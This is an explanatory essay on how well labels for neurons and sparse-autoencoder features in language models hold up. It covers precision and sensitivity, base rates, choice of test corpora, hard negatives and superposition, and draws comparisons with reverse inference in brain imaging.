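On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the examples that matched their labels (sensitivity), and only 50 percent of the examples that activated them matched the label (precision). A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues call the first number precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

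The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired labels with neurons at random. The labels therefore contain real information, but much less than their original scores suggest. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. Precision also depends on the mixture of sentences in the test, so it may differ in ordinary text.

The original scores didn't identify the better labels either, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because every label in the audit already had a high score, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Huang and colleagues also point to the small sample of passages. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in 0.1 percent of passages, the probability that five random passages expose the mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵, or 0.5 percent.

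A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad because it matches every activation, but the feature is inactive on most instances of the word. The feature therefore appears to have low sensitivity. With the narrower label "stop after don't", the feature is active on every match but also on "won't stop", so it appears to have low precision.

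Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too broad, because those inputs don't include similar text that the feature ignores. People also write labels that are too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels. The experts had labelled 101 features "plural nouns", although their notes specified narrower uses for some, such as plural nouns in algebra or in scientific writing.

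One remedy is to test labels on text that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that such sentences are better at exposing wrong labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* likewise includes passages on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. In the earthquake example, passages like these would probably include many of the 800 that random sampling misses.

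### Measuring what a feature misses

When a feature is inactive on text that matches its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may respond to only some cases of a concept for no obvious reason. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, partly because unbiased samples of text about a concept are hard to produce. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

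Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem of bad labels by not using labels. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Adding an automatically written label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which the team attributes to overly general labels.

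Researchers tested 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard labelling test, 82 (6 percent) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those were active on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new passages were poor examples, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples. They judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals, almost the same as the 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature.

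Autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a "maths" feature may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead.

These averages may be too optimistic. The team excluded features that were rare or that stopped responding when the passages were shortened, which removed 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders. The method also tests only text that closely resembles the known examples, so it can't detect failures when the same content appears in a very different form.

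Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such a change of form using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Switching alphabets changes the letters but not the words. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets through the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", then measured how often those features were inactive on other versions of the sentence.

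| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text common in the model's training data, where Serbian is rare and Serbian Cyrillic probably rarer. In a manual check, the labels mostly fitted their strongest examples, so a reader could not have detected the failures from those examples.

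The gap between English and Serbian partly results from the method, because Karne selected features that were active on the English and Russian versions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, which is the most convincing result. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. A feature for Olympic athletes that was active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss, so the figures may overstate how often a monitor checking every token would fail.

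### What activates a component and what it does

These scores all measure how well a label describes the inputs that activate a component. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from describing what happens after the component activates, and recommend doing both. Inputs alone provide only correlational evidence, and researchers can often find a plausible theme in the inputs that most strongly activate even an arbitrary direction in a model's activation space.

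The simplest way to describe a component's output is to multiply its direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into scores for every possible next token. The result shows which tokens the component directly makes more or less likely. But a component in an early layer may act mainly by changing what later layers do, and researchers need ablation or activation patching to measure these indirect effects.

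Input and output descriptions of the same feature can differ without either being wrong. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a feature that is most active on the word "the" in mathematical text and makes words such as "denominator" and "latter" more likely. The input label "the in mathematics" omits other words that activate the feature, such as "special" and "this". The output description, "predicts a noun phrase in mathematical text", accounts for these words too, because nouns often follow them.

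Describing a feature by its effect on the model's output may also explain its low sensitivity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Removing it lowers the predicted probability of "s" more than that of any other token. The feature may therefore respond to apostrophes that "s" is likely to follow, as in "it's" but not "don't", which would make the label "apostrophes" too broad.

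Bricken and colleagues tested how well labels based on inputs predict effects on output. They gave Claude the label of a feature or neuron and asked whether activating it would make a particular token more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The features and neurons came from a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is unusually direct.

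In larger models, researchers have to test a feature's effect on the output separately. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, and on other coding errors such as dividing by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English. They point out that these observations show only what the feature responds to. When they raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message, which is evidence that the feature also influences how the model handles errors.

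Some researchers now use both kinds of evidence from the start. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 label each feature using the passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. This should produce fuller descriptions. But according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers often test a label by describing the component again with a different method. If the label was partly based on the component's effects, those effects can't serve as an independent check.

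## Choosing the inputs that set a component's base rates

A label's score depends on the inputs researchers use to test it. In an example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" gets a perfect IoU of 1, while "animal" gets 0.5 because it also covers the three wild animals. If researchers replace those three pictures with a car, a chair and a tree, "animal" also scores 1, although the neuron has not changed, and the test can no longer distinguish the two labels.

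An input distribution is a collection of inputs together with how often each kind occurs. A component's precision and, strictly speaking, its selectivity are defined only for a specified input distribution.

### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose a feature is active on 90 percent of the tokens that express a concept and on 1 percent of all other tokens. If b is the base rate, the share of all tokens that express the concept, then:

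precision = 0.9 × b / [0.9 × b + 0.01 × (1 − b)]

For a collection of 100,000 tokens, this gives:

| Base rate | Active, with the concept | Active, without it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A researcher could correctly report that a feature for a medical concept has 91 percent precision on medical articles. Someone who used the same feature on general web text might find that 11 of 12 activations were false alarms.

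The likelihood ratio is 90 in every row only because the example holds both activation rates fixed. In real text, the 1 percent activation rate depends on the mix of tokens without the concept, just as the likelihood ratio for Broca's area depends on which other tasks are in BrainMap.

### Moving an estimate to another distribution

If both activation rates stay the same, researchers can convert a precision from one base rate to another:

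new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The old and new odds are the odds that an active token expresses the concept, and the prior odds are the odds that any token does. In the example, a precision of 91 percent means odds of 10 to 1. Lowering the base rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent divides the prior odds by 111, from 1:9 to 1:999. The new odds are 10/111, or 0.09, which is a precision of 8 percent.

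This formula fails if the mix of non-examples changes. Suppose the false-alarm rate of 1 percent is an average of 0.5 percent on ordinary prose and 5.5 percent on code, and code makes up 10 percent of the non-examples. For a coding assistant, code might make up 90 percent of the non-examples. The average false-alarm rate is then 5 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 18. At a base rate of 10 percent, the precision is 67 percent, but the formula would give 91 percent because it still uses the old ratio.

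The mix of examples can also change. For example, Karne's features missed far more sentences in Serbian than in English, so a sensitivity measured on English would be too high for Serbian.

Researchers can correct for known changes by giving each input, x, a weight:

w(x) = P(x in the new distribution) / P(x in the old distribution)

new precision = (sum of w for active inputs with the concept) / (sum of w for all active inputs)

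Nobody knows the probability of an individual text, so in practice researchers would sort inputs into types and use each type's share. In the coding example, each non-example in code gets a weight of 9, and each one in prose gets 1/9.

Weighting can't make up for inputs missing from the old collection. If it contained no code, calculating the weight for code would require dividing by zero, and the data couldn't show how often the feature is active on code. Having only a few examples is little better. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 passages are agent transcripts, which record a model carrying out a task with tools, and that half of the new distribution consists of such transcripts. Each one gets a weight of 500. By a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the whole collection is then about as informative as 40 unweighted passages.

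The measured effect of intervening on a component also depends on the choice of inputs. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* points out that researchers usually report an intervention's average effect over a dataset. If ablating a component raises a score by 2 points on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the rest, the average is a gain of half a point. If the dataset contained only the second half, the average would be a loss of 1 point.

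### One neuron, several concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron can appear to encode different concepts in different datasets. They ran BERT on sentences from four datasets (Wikipedia, books, Quora questions and a question-answering benchmark) and looked at the sentences in each that activated a neuron most strongly. Within a dataset, these sentences often had an obvious theme, but for some neurons, such as number 221, the theme changed with the dataset.

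To measure how common this was, the study had annotators look for patterns in the sentences without knowing where each set came from. On average, they found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, whereas a neuron that encoded a single concept everywhere should have only one. Linear combinations of neurons gave similar results, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't solve the problem.

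Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. First, each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. For example, the strongest examples for a neuron that responds to lists of names might be film casts in Wikipedia and wedding guests in novels, and a researcher who saw only one dataset would choose a label that was too narrow. Second, BERT represents sentences with similar meanings by similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, even if the direction itself has no meaning. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there, which may have inflated the figure of 2.5.

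The paper distinguishes dataset-level concepts, which describe a neuron's behaviour within one dataset, from global concepts, which hold across datasets. A dataset-level label can be accurate within its dataset, but the illusion arises when someone applies it to other text.

A more varied corpus may reduce the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict one particular token, using the Pile, a large corpus built from many smaller datasets. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of these datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Two datasets are also a fairly weak check, because a varied corpus does not guarantee varied top-ranked examples.

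Some disagreement between datasets is noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much label scores depend on the method by scoring features of two language models on the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code and C4 (web text). One of the scores was the correlation between real and predicted activations that Bills and colleagues used. The smaller model's average correlation ranged only from 0.57 to 0.71 across the corpora, but the scores of individual features were very unstable. The intraclass correlation across corpora, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, was 0.03 in one model and 0.16 in the other.

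When Van der Ben and colleagues drew new random examples from a single corpus, the intraclass correlation was slightly below zero in both models. The low agreement between corpora is therefore poor evidence that the features changed their meaning, although a feature may behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. To show a change in meaning, researchers would need to score each feature on several samples from each corpus and find larger differences between corpora than within them. The team recommends that papers report the corpus, the number of random draws and at least one measure of stability.

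### Random and hard negatives

To test a label, researchers also need negatives, passages where the feature is inactive. They often pick these at random, as *DECODE* (2026) does. Random negatives are representative of ordinary text, but they rarely resemble the activating passages.

A feature might be active only on violins but have the label "musical instruments". If 1 passage in 10,000 mentions a violin and 10 in 10,000 mention other instruments, the feature is active on only 1 in 11 of the passages that match its label, a sensitivity of 9 percent. These low frequencies are realistic. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that activating passages make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant text for each feature.

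Each feature's label was tested on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. If a feature responds to only one instrument and the non-activating passages are random, there is only about a 10 percent chance that any of those passages mentions another instrument, so the label "musical instruments" will usually get a perfect score. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that this problem would get worse as autoencoders grew and their features became more specific.

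In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (NeurIPS 2025), Ma and colleagues instead choose negatives that closely resemble the activating sentences. If 60 of the 100 negatives in the violin example mentioned other instruments, the label would be wrong about all 60, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) would fall from 100 to 70 percent. The team reports that close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also replaced one-sentence labels with structured labels with several components, which can describe a feature that responds to more than one thing.

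Researchers disagree about what makes a negative hard. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses passages that activate a feature with a similar direction, and reports those results separately from the results for random negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses passages on which the feature is weakly active but below a threshold. Its tests combine 10 of these with 10 passages where the activation is zero. A label that was right about every activating and zero-activation passage but wrong about every weakly active one would still score 75 percent, so a combined score can hide the errors that hard negatives are meant to catch.

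Badly constructed negatives can also reveal the answer. In a test called fuzzing, researchers highlight some tokens in each passage, and a language model uses the label to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that one version of the software highlighted about twice as many tokens in the negatives as in the positives. In a reconstruction of tests on a Gemma model, a rule that only counted the highlighted tokens scored 0.98, while the language models given the labels scored 0.79.

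Hard negatives are better for finding the limits of a label, but they can't show how often it fails in ordinary text, because researchers decide how many near misses to include. To estimate how often it fails there, researchers can measure the error rate separately for near misses and for other passages, then weight each rate by how common that kind of passage is in ordinary text. In the violin example, this recovers the sensitivity of 9 percent.

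### Which question each collection answers

| Inputs | Question |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | What does the component respond to in the text that shaped most of the model? |
| Chat logs | What does it respond to when people talk to the model? |
| Deployment traffic | How often would its activation be misleading in current use? |
| Agent transcripts | Does its label still hold during long tasks with code and tools? |
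| Balanced synthetic sets | Can it distinguish the concept from chosen alternatives? |
| Adversarial inputs | Can someone make the label fail on purpose? |

Chat logs record past use, so they can differ from current deployment traffic. If a company adds a coding tool to its chatbot, logs from the previous month will contain too little code. Deployment traffic has the right mix of inputs by definition, but it keeps changing, is usually private and may contain very few examples of a rare concept.

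With agent transcripts, researchers also need to say whether one case is a token or a whole transcript. If false alarms were independent, a feature with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per token would almost certainly be active somewhere in a transcript of 1,000 tokens. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which makes this less likely, but precision per token can still be far higher than precision per transcript. Long transcripts also contain patterns that short passages leave out. Paulo and colleagues wrote labels from passages of 32 tokens and expected these labels to be poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts.

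Synthetic text lets researchers create as many examples of a rare concept as they need. It can also expose a label that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. A language model generated text from this label, but none of it activated the feature, which responds to the programming language Dart. Another label, "third-person singular verbs", failed in the same way because its feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

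A balanced dataset has a base rate of 50 percent, so precision measured on it almost never matches precision in use. Researchers could instead estimate sensitivity from synthetic examples and the false-alarm rate from deployment traffic. This would be useful for rare states such as deception, provided the synthetic examples resemble real ones.

The error rate on adversarial inputs is even less informative, because someone has searched for the errors, as Ma, Liang and colleagues did with supposed reasoning features. Adversarial inputs are the right test for a monitor that people have a reason to evade, because those people will look for its weaknesses and so change the distribution of inputs.

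### The data behind a sparse autoencoder

Researchers choose one distribution before they test any feature, when they select the text used to train the autoencoder. Nothing in its training pushes the autoencoder to learn a feature for a concept that never occurs in that text. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally got their own feature only in larger dictionaries. Researchers studying a rare concept may therefore find no feature for it, even if the model represents it.

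Paulo and colleagues ran an autoencoder with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15 percent of the features in each layer were never active. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, this fell to 5 percent. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 percent were never active, even with the shorter passages. A researcher with only the RedPajama results might have called many of these features dead, when the passages were too short or came from a source too unlike the training data.

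The training data can also affect which concepts share a feature. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a simplified model in which the chance that two concepts occur together determines how much the best autoencoder mixes them. For example, if contracts and signatures nearly always appeared together, one feature could cover both with little loss. The label "contracts" would then seem accurate until someone tested the feature on signatures without contracts, such as autographs.

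Features can still generalise beyond their training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge. Paulo and colleagues found that their labels scored about the same whether or not the examples came from the autoencoder's training data. However, they compared averages over more than 500 features, and van der Ben's results show that individual scores can change a lot while the average stays stable.

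### Is any distribution privileged?

An event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequencies. An insurer could estimate a driver's risk from all drivers, from drivers of the same age or from drivers in the same town, and get three different answers. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the reference class problem. Similarly, a token in a conversation about software can be grouped with tokens from all text, from all chats or from chats about software, and a feature may have a different precision in each group.

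The best candidate for a privileged distribution is the one the model was trained on. Training adjusted every component according to its effect on the model's performance on that text, and common inputs had more influence than rare ones. In biology, many philosophers hold that the function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts were selected for pumping, whatever else they do today. By the same reasoning, a component's role is whatever it contributed during training. This standard doesn't depend on researchers' interests, so they can't switch to a corpus that makes their label look more accurate.

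But developers usually train a model in stages, first on a huge corpus and then on conversations and tasks. A component may acquire a new role in a later stage that contributes only a small share of the tokens. Counting every token equally would give that stage almost no weight, and any other weighting needs a justification. Researchers cannot avoid the choice by using all possible inputs, because most strings of tokens are gibberish. But they can look for a label that holds in every kind of text they test, which is what Bolukbasi and colleagues mean by a global concept.

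Another view is that the right distribution depends on the purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a particular distribution of questions about a system. Several explanations may fit the same observations but disagree about new cases, so an explanation should be judged by whether it predicts the cases someone needs it for. A hospital that uses a feature to flag dangerous advice needs to know the feature's precision on the hospital's own conversations. Relying on the feature's precision across the whole internet, however carefully measured, could lead the hospital to ignore real warnings or trust false ones.

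Researchers could choose the purpose after seeing the results. They can guard against this by naming the distribution in advance and publishing the activation rates for each type of text, so that others can reweight them.

The purpose-relative view is clearly right for reading a state, because a reading is a claim about a particular case, and the relevant error rates are those for similar cases. The training distribution is a more reasonable choice when researchers assign a role to a component, especially if they want to explain why the component exists. Even then, it supports only a claim about what the component did during training, and anyone who applies the label to other inputs needs evidence from those inputs.

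Brain databases have no comparable distribution to use as a default. BrainMap and Neurosynth sample the tasks that researchers chose to study and could run in a scanner, not the activities of daily life or the conditions in which brains evolved. Neurosynth's uniform prior corrects only for how common each term is.

A text corpus also reflects somebody's choices. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that even researchers who try to study a network without a prior theory make assumptions when they decide which components and conditions to examine. But they can revise their choice of inputs more easily than brain imaging researchers can. If they suspect that a feature's false-alarm rate is higher on code, they can run another million tokens of code through the model, while filling a gap in Neurosynth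 requires new experiments on people.

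## Units with several functions and the vocabulary used to describe them

Suppose an electrician finds that one circuit in a house draws power when people cook, clean or play music. The circuit may have three separate uses. It may instead have one job, powering the kitchen, in which case "cooking", "cleaning" and "music" are the wrong categories. Or the meter may be combining two circuits, each of which would look more specialised if measured separately.

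Low selectivity has the same possible explanations in a brain region as in an artificial neuron: the part may do several jobs, the list of jobs may be wrong, or the part may be the wrong unit to study. A more representative set of tasks or inputs would give a better estimate of selectivity but would not explain why it is low.

### Neural reuse

In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) argues that most brain regions contribute to several tasks, because existing circuits often acquire new uses during evolution and development while keeping their old ones. Anderson distinguishes a circuit's "working", the basic operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks it contributes to. For example, magnetic stimulation over the left angular gyrus disrupted both awareness of the fingers and the ability to compare magnitudes. Anderson suggests that both uses may depend on a circuit that works as a storage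 array.

To find out how common reuse is, Anderson took 1,469 fMRI experiments from 11 domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics, and counted how many domains each brain region was active in.

| | Small regions | Large regions |
|---|---|---|
| Active in at least one domain | 968 | 66 |
| Active in two or more domains | 889 (92%) | 65 (98%) |
| Average number of domains | 4.3 | 9.1 |

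Few regions are active in only one domain, but these counts measure selectivity poorly, because a single experiment is enough to add a domain. The experiments reported 10,701 activations, or about 11 per small region. If 60 percent of a region's activations came from language and the rest came equally from the other ten domains, 11 activations would cover an average of 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.96¹¹) = 4.6 domains. Anderson's average of 4.3 is therefore compatible with regions that strongly favour one domain.

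A later review, Anderson and Penner-Wilger's *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (2013), reports a better measure, which runs from 0 for a region active in only one domain to 1 for a region equally active in all 11. The average was 0.70 for 78 large regions and 0.52 for 595 small ones. Large regions may score higher because they combine smaller, more specialised ones. But the small regions averaged only about ten experiments each, and so few would lower a region's score even if it had no preference among domains.

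If language and emotion use many of the same regions, something else must make them different. Anderson's answer is that the regions work with different partners. To test this, Anderson and colleagues built a network for each of ten domains, connecting two regions if they were active together more often than their separate activation rates predicted. The overlap between two networks is:

overlap = 2 × number of shared parts / (parts in network 1 + parts in network 2)

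The average overlap was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for connections, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 in random networks of the same size. Domains therefore share more regions but fewer connections than expected by chance. These differences are modest, but they fit reuse better than the idea that each domain has its own module, which predicts little overlap in either regions or connections.

### More abstract functions

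Cathy Price and Karl Friston (2005) think the problem is the list of functions used to describe brain regions. Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, discusses their example, the left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. In 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues reported that this region was more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards. They concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words, and it became known as the visual word form area.

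Price and Friston point out that the region also responds in contrasts unrelated to seeing words. It is more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects, and it responds when people name patches of colour or read braille by touch. They propose describing each region's function in terms abstract enough to explain all of its activity. For this region they suggest "sensorimotor integration", meaning that it combines perception with movement.

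Assigning a region an abstract function can make reverse inference reliable but uninformative. If the region is active only during sensorimotor integration, its activity guarantees that sensorimotor integration is taking place. But Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex performs sensorimotor integration at some level of description, so it is hard to think of a cognitive theory that the activity could contradict. Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion, because a process that every task engages has a prior probability of 1, and its posterior probability is also 1 whether or not the region is active.

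Klein compares the region to a piston in a diesel truck. The piston usually helps drive the truck, but helps slow it down when the driver uses the engine brake. A description that covers both uses, such as "speeds up the truck, slows it down or keeps its speed steady", also applies to everything else under the bonnet.

This shows only that the most general description may sometimes be useless. Klein also describes a computer program that performs Fourier transforms, which convert a signal into its frequencies. One application uses it to compress images and another to separate audio channels. The description "converts a signal into its frequencies" covers both uses and still excludes most of what computers do. An abstract label for a brain region can be informative in the same way if it implies that some tasks will *not* activate the region.

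### Functions that depend on context

Klein would keep specific functions but limit each one to a context:

1. In context C, the region identifies word forms.
2. The region is active during a new task.
3. The new task belongs to context C.
4. Therefore the new task involves identifying word forms.

This argument is valid, unlike the three-step argument that Poldrack criticised. Klein uses "context" to mean the whole network of regions working together. The fusiform region could identify word forms as part of one network and do something else as part of another.

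Some evidence suggests that a brain region can work with different regions in different tasks. *Allocating structure to function* describes a study by McIntosh and colleagues of a temporal region and a prefrontal region that both contribute to identifying faces and to spatial attention. A parietal region cooperated strongly with the temporal region during the face task but more strongly with the prefrontal region during the attention task.

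A region's function can also change with experience. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days. Magnetic stimulation showed that their visual cortex had become causally involved in touch.

Other philosophers have developed or qualified this approach. Daniel Burnston (2016) defends a contextualist account of how functions map onto brain areas. Joseph McCaffrey (2015) argues that no single strategy suits every region, because regions differ in how they perform several functions. An abstract label might be best for one region and a set of context-specific labels for another. This is plausible, but researchers would then need evidence about each region before choosing how to describe it.

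The third premise of Klein's argument is the hardest to establish. Researchers usually assume that similar tasks use the same network, but they may disagree about which tasks are similar. For example, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that part of the fusiform gyrus was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as evidence of a module for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast but argued that people recognise faces and houses by the same process, which works somewhat differently for each.

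### Revising the list of mental processes

Researchers can use brain data to test whether they have grouped tasks correctly. The Cognitive Atlas, an online project led by Poldrack, lists mental processes and tasks, along with how researchers think they are related. Poldrack and Yarkoni have proposed comparing such lists with large imaging databases and revising any categories that don't match differences in brain activity.

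Klein describes an early study in which Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) used BrainMap to find contrasts meant to isolate four supposed parts of cognitive control: choosing a response, inhibiting a response, switching between tasks and working memory. They then tested how well a classifier could distinguish the activity patterns for each pair. Most pairs were fairly distinct, but task switching was significantly harder to distinguish from the others. Klein takes this as a reason to consider dropping task switching from the list.

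The patterns for the other processes overlapped too, so the study couldn't assign each process its own region. Klein suspects that each one depends on the joint activity of more basic components.

One objection is that the analysis may only reproduce the categories people had already sorted the experiments into. Suppose the brain processes words and pictures differently but has no separate processes for memory and attention. If 80 percent of the "memory" experiments use words and 80 percent of the "attention" experiments use pictures, a classifier that only distinguishes words from pictures will label 80 percent of the experiments correctly, which will make memory and attention look like real categories.

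One reply is that a category can still fail the test, as task switching did. Such a failure helps researchers remove a category but not find a better one. For that, they could group individual experiments by their patterns of activity, without using the labels, and then look for what each group has in common. In the example, this would reveal the division between words and pictures, but it could not reveal a division between tasks that nobody had scanned.

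New experiments would answer the objection better. If researchers used words and pictures equally often in memory and attention tasks, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50 percent, and the researchers would discover the mistake. The existing database can suggest a new category, but testing it requires tasks chosen to separate it from the old one.

### More features than neurons

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and people's names. A more abstract label is unlikely to describe the neuron better, because these inputs may have nothing in common.

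The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such a network cannot dedicate a neuron to each feature, so some neurons must respond to several features. The network can instead represent each feature as a direction in its activation space, but these directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

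Here is an example with three features and two neurons. The directions are 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Rain | −1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same activation for cats and taxes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the feature's row and adds the results. Text about cats gives a reading of about 1 for cats (0.5² + 0.87²) and −0.5 for each of the other features. If the network sets negative readings to zero, only the reading for cats remains, so two neurons are enough to identify the right feature.

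This works less well when several features are present. Text about both cats and taxes produces activations of 1 and 0, which give a reading of only 0.5 for each topic. When all three topics are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects none of them. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for rare features. If each topic is independently present 1 percent of the time, about 2 percent of text about cats also involves at least one of the others. If each is present half of the time, the figure is 75 percent.

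*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network stored only the two most important. When they were rare, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Each active feature then produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, which the network can remove by setting small readings to zero.

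Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct. For instance, a network could store two features in two neurons along the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 would respond equally to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

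A sparse autoencoder changes the unit of study from neurons to directions. In the example with cats, taxes and rain, an ideal autoencoder would have one feature for each row of the table, each active for only one topic.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) review evidence that a network is easier to interpret when it is described by sparse features instead of its original dimensions. In one study, people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list. They were right 57 percent of the time when the lists came from the original dimensions of a set of word representations, and 71 percent when they came from sparse features. This shows that sparse features group words in ways that people recognise more easily, but it doesn't show that the network uses those features.

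### Splitting and combining features

Researchers once hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made up of features that cannot be broken down further.

One reason for doubt was feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

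Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by moving features from one dictionary into another. They found that 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features, one of which responded to the phrase "make sure", generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, so it had been missing information. Adding features that did have a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice.

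Larger dictionaries also combine simple features. In an example that Leask and colleagues credit to Lewis Smith (2024), a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one.

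Training favours the larger set because it penalises active features. Suppose blue and square are signals of strength 1 at right angles. In some autoencoders, the penalty is the sum of the strengths of all active features, so representing a blue square with the two simple features incurs a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature would produce exactly the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

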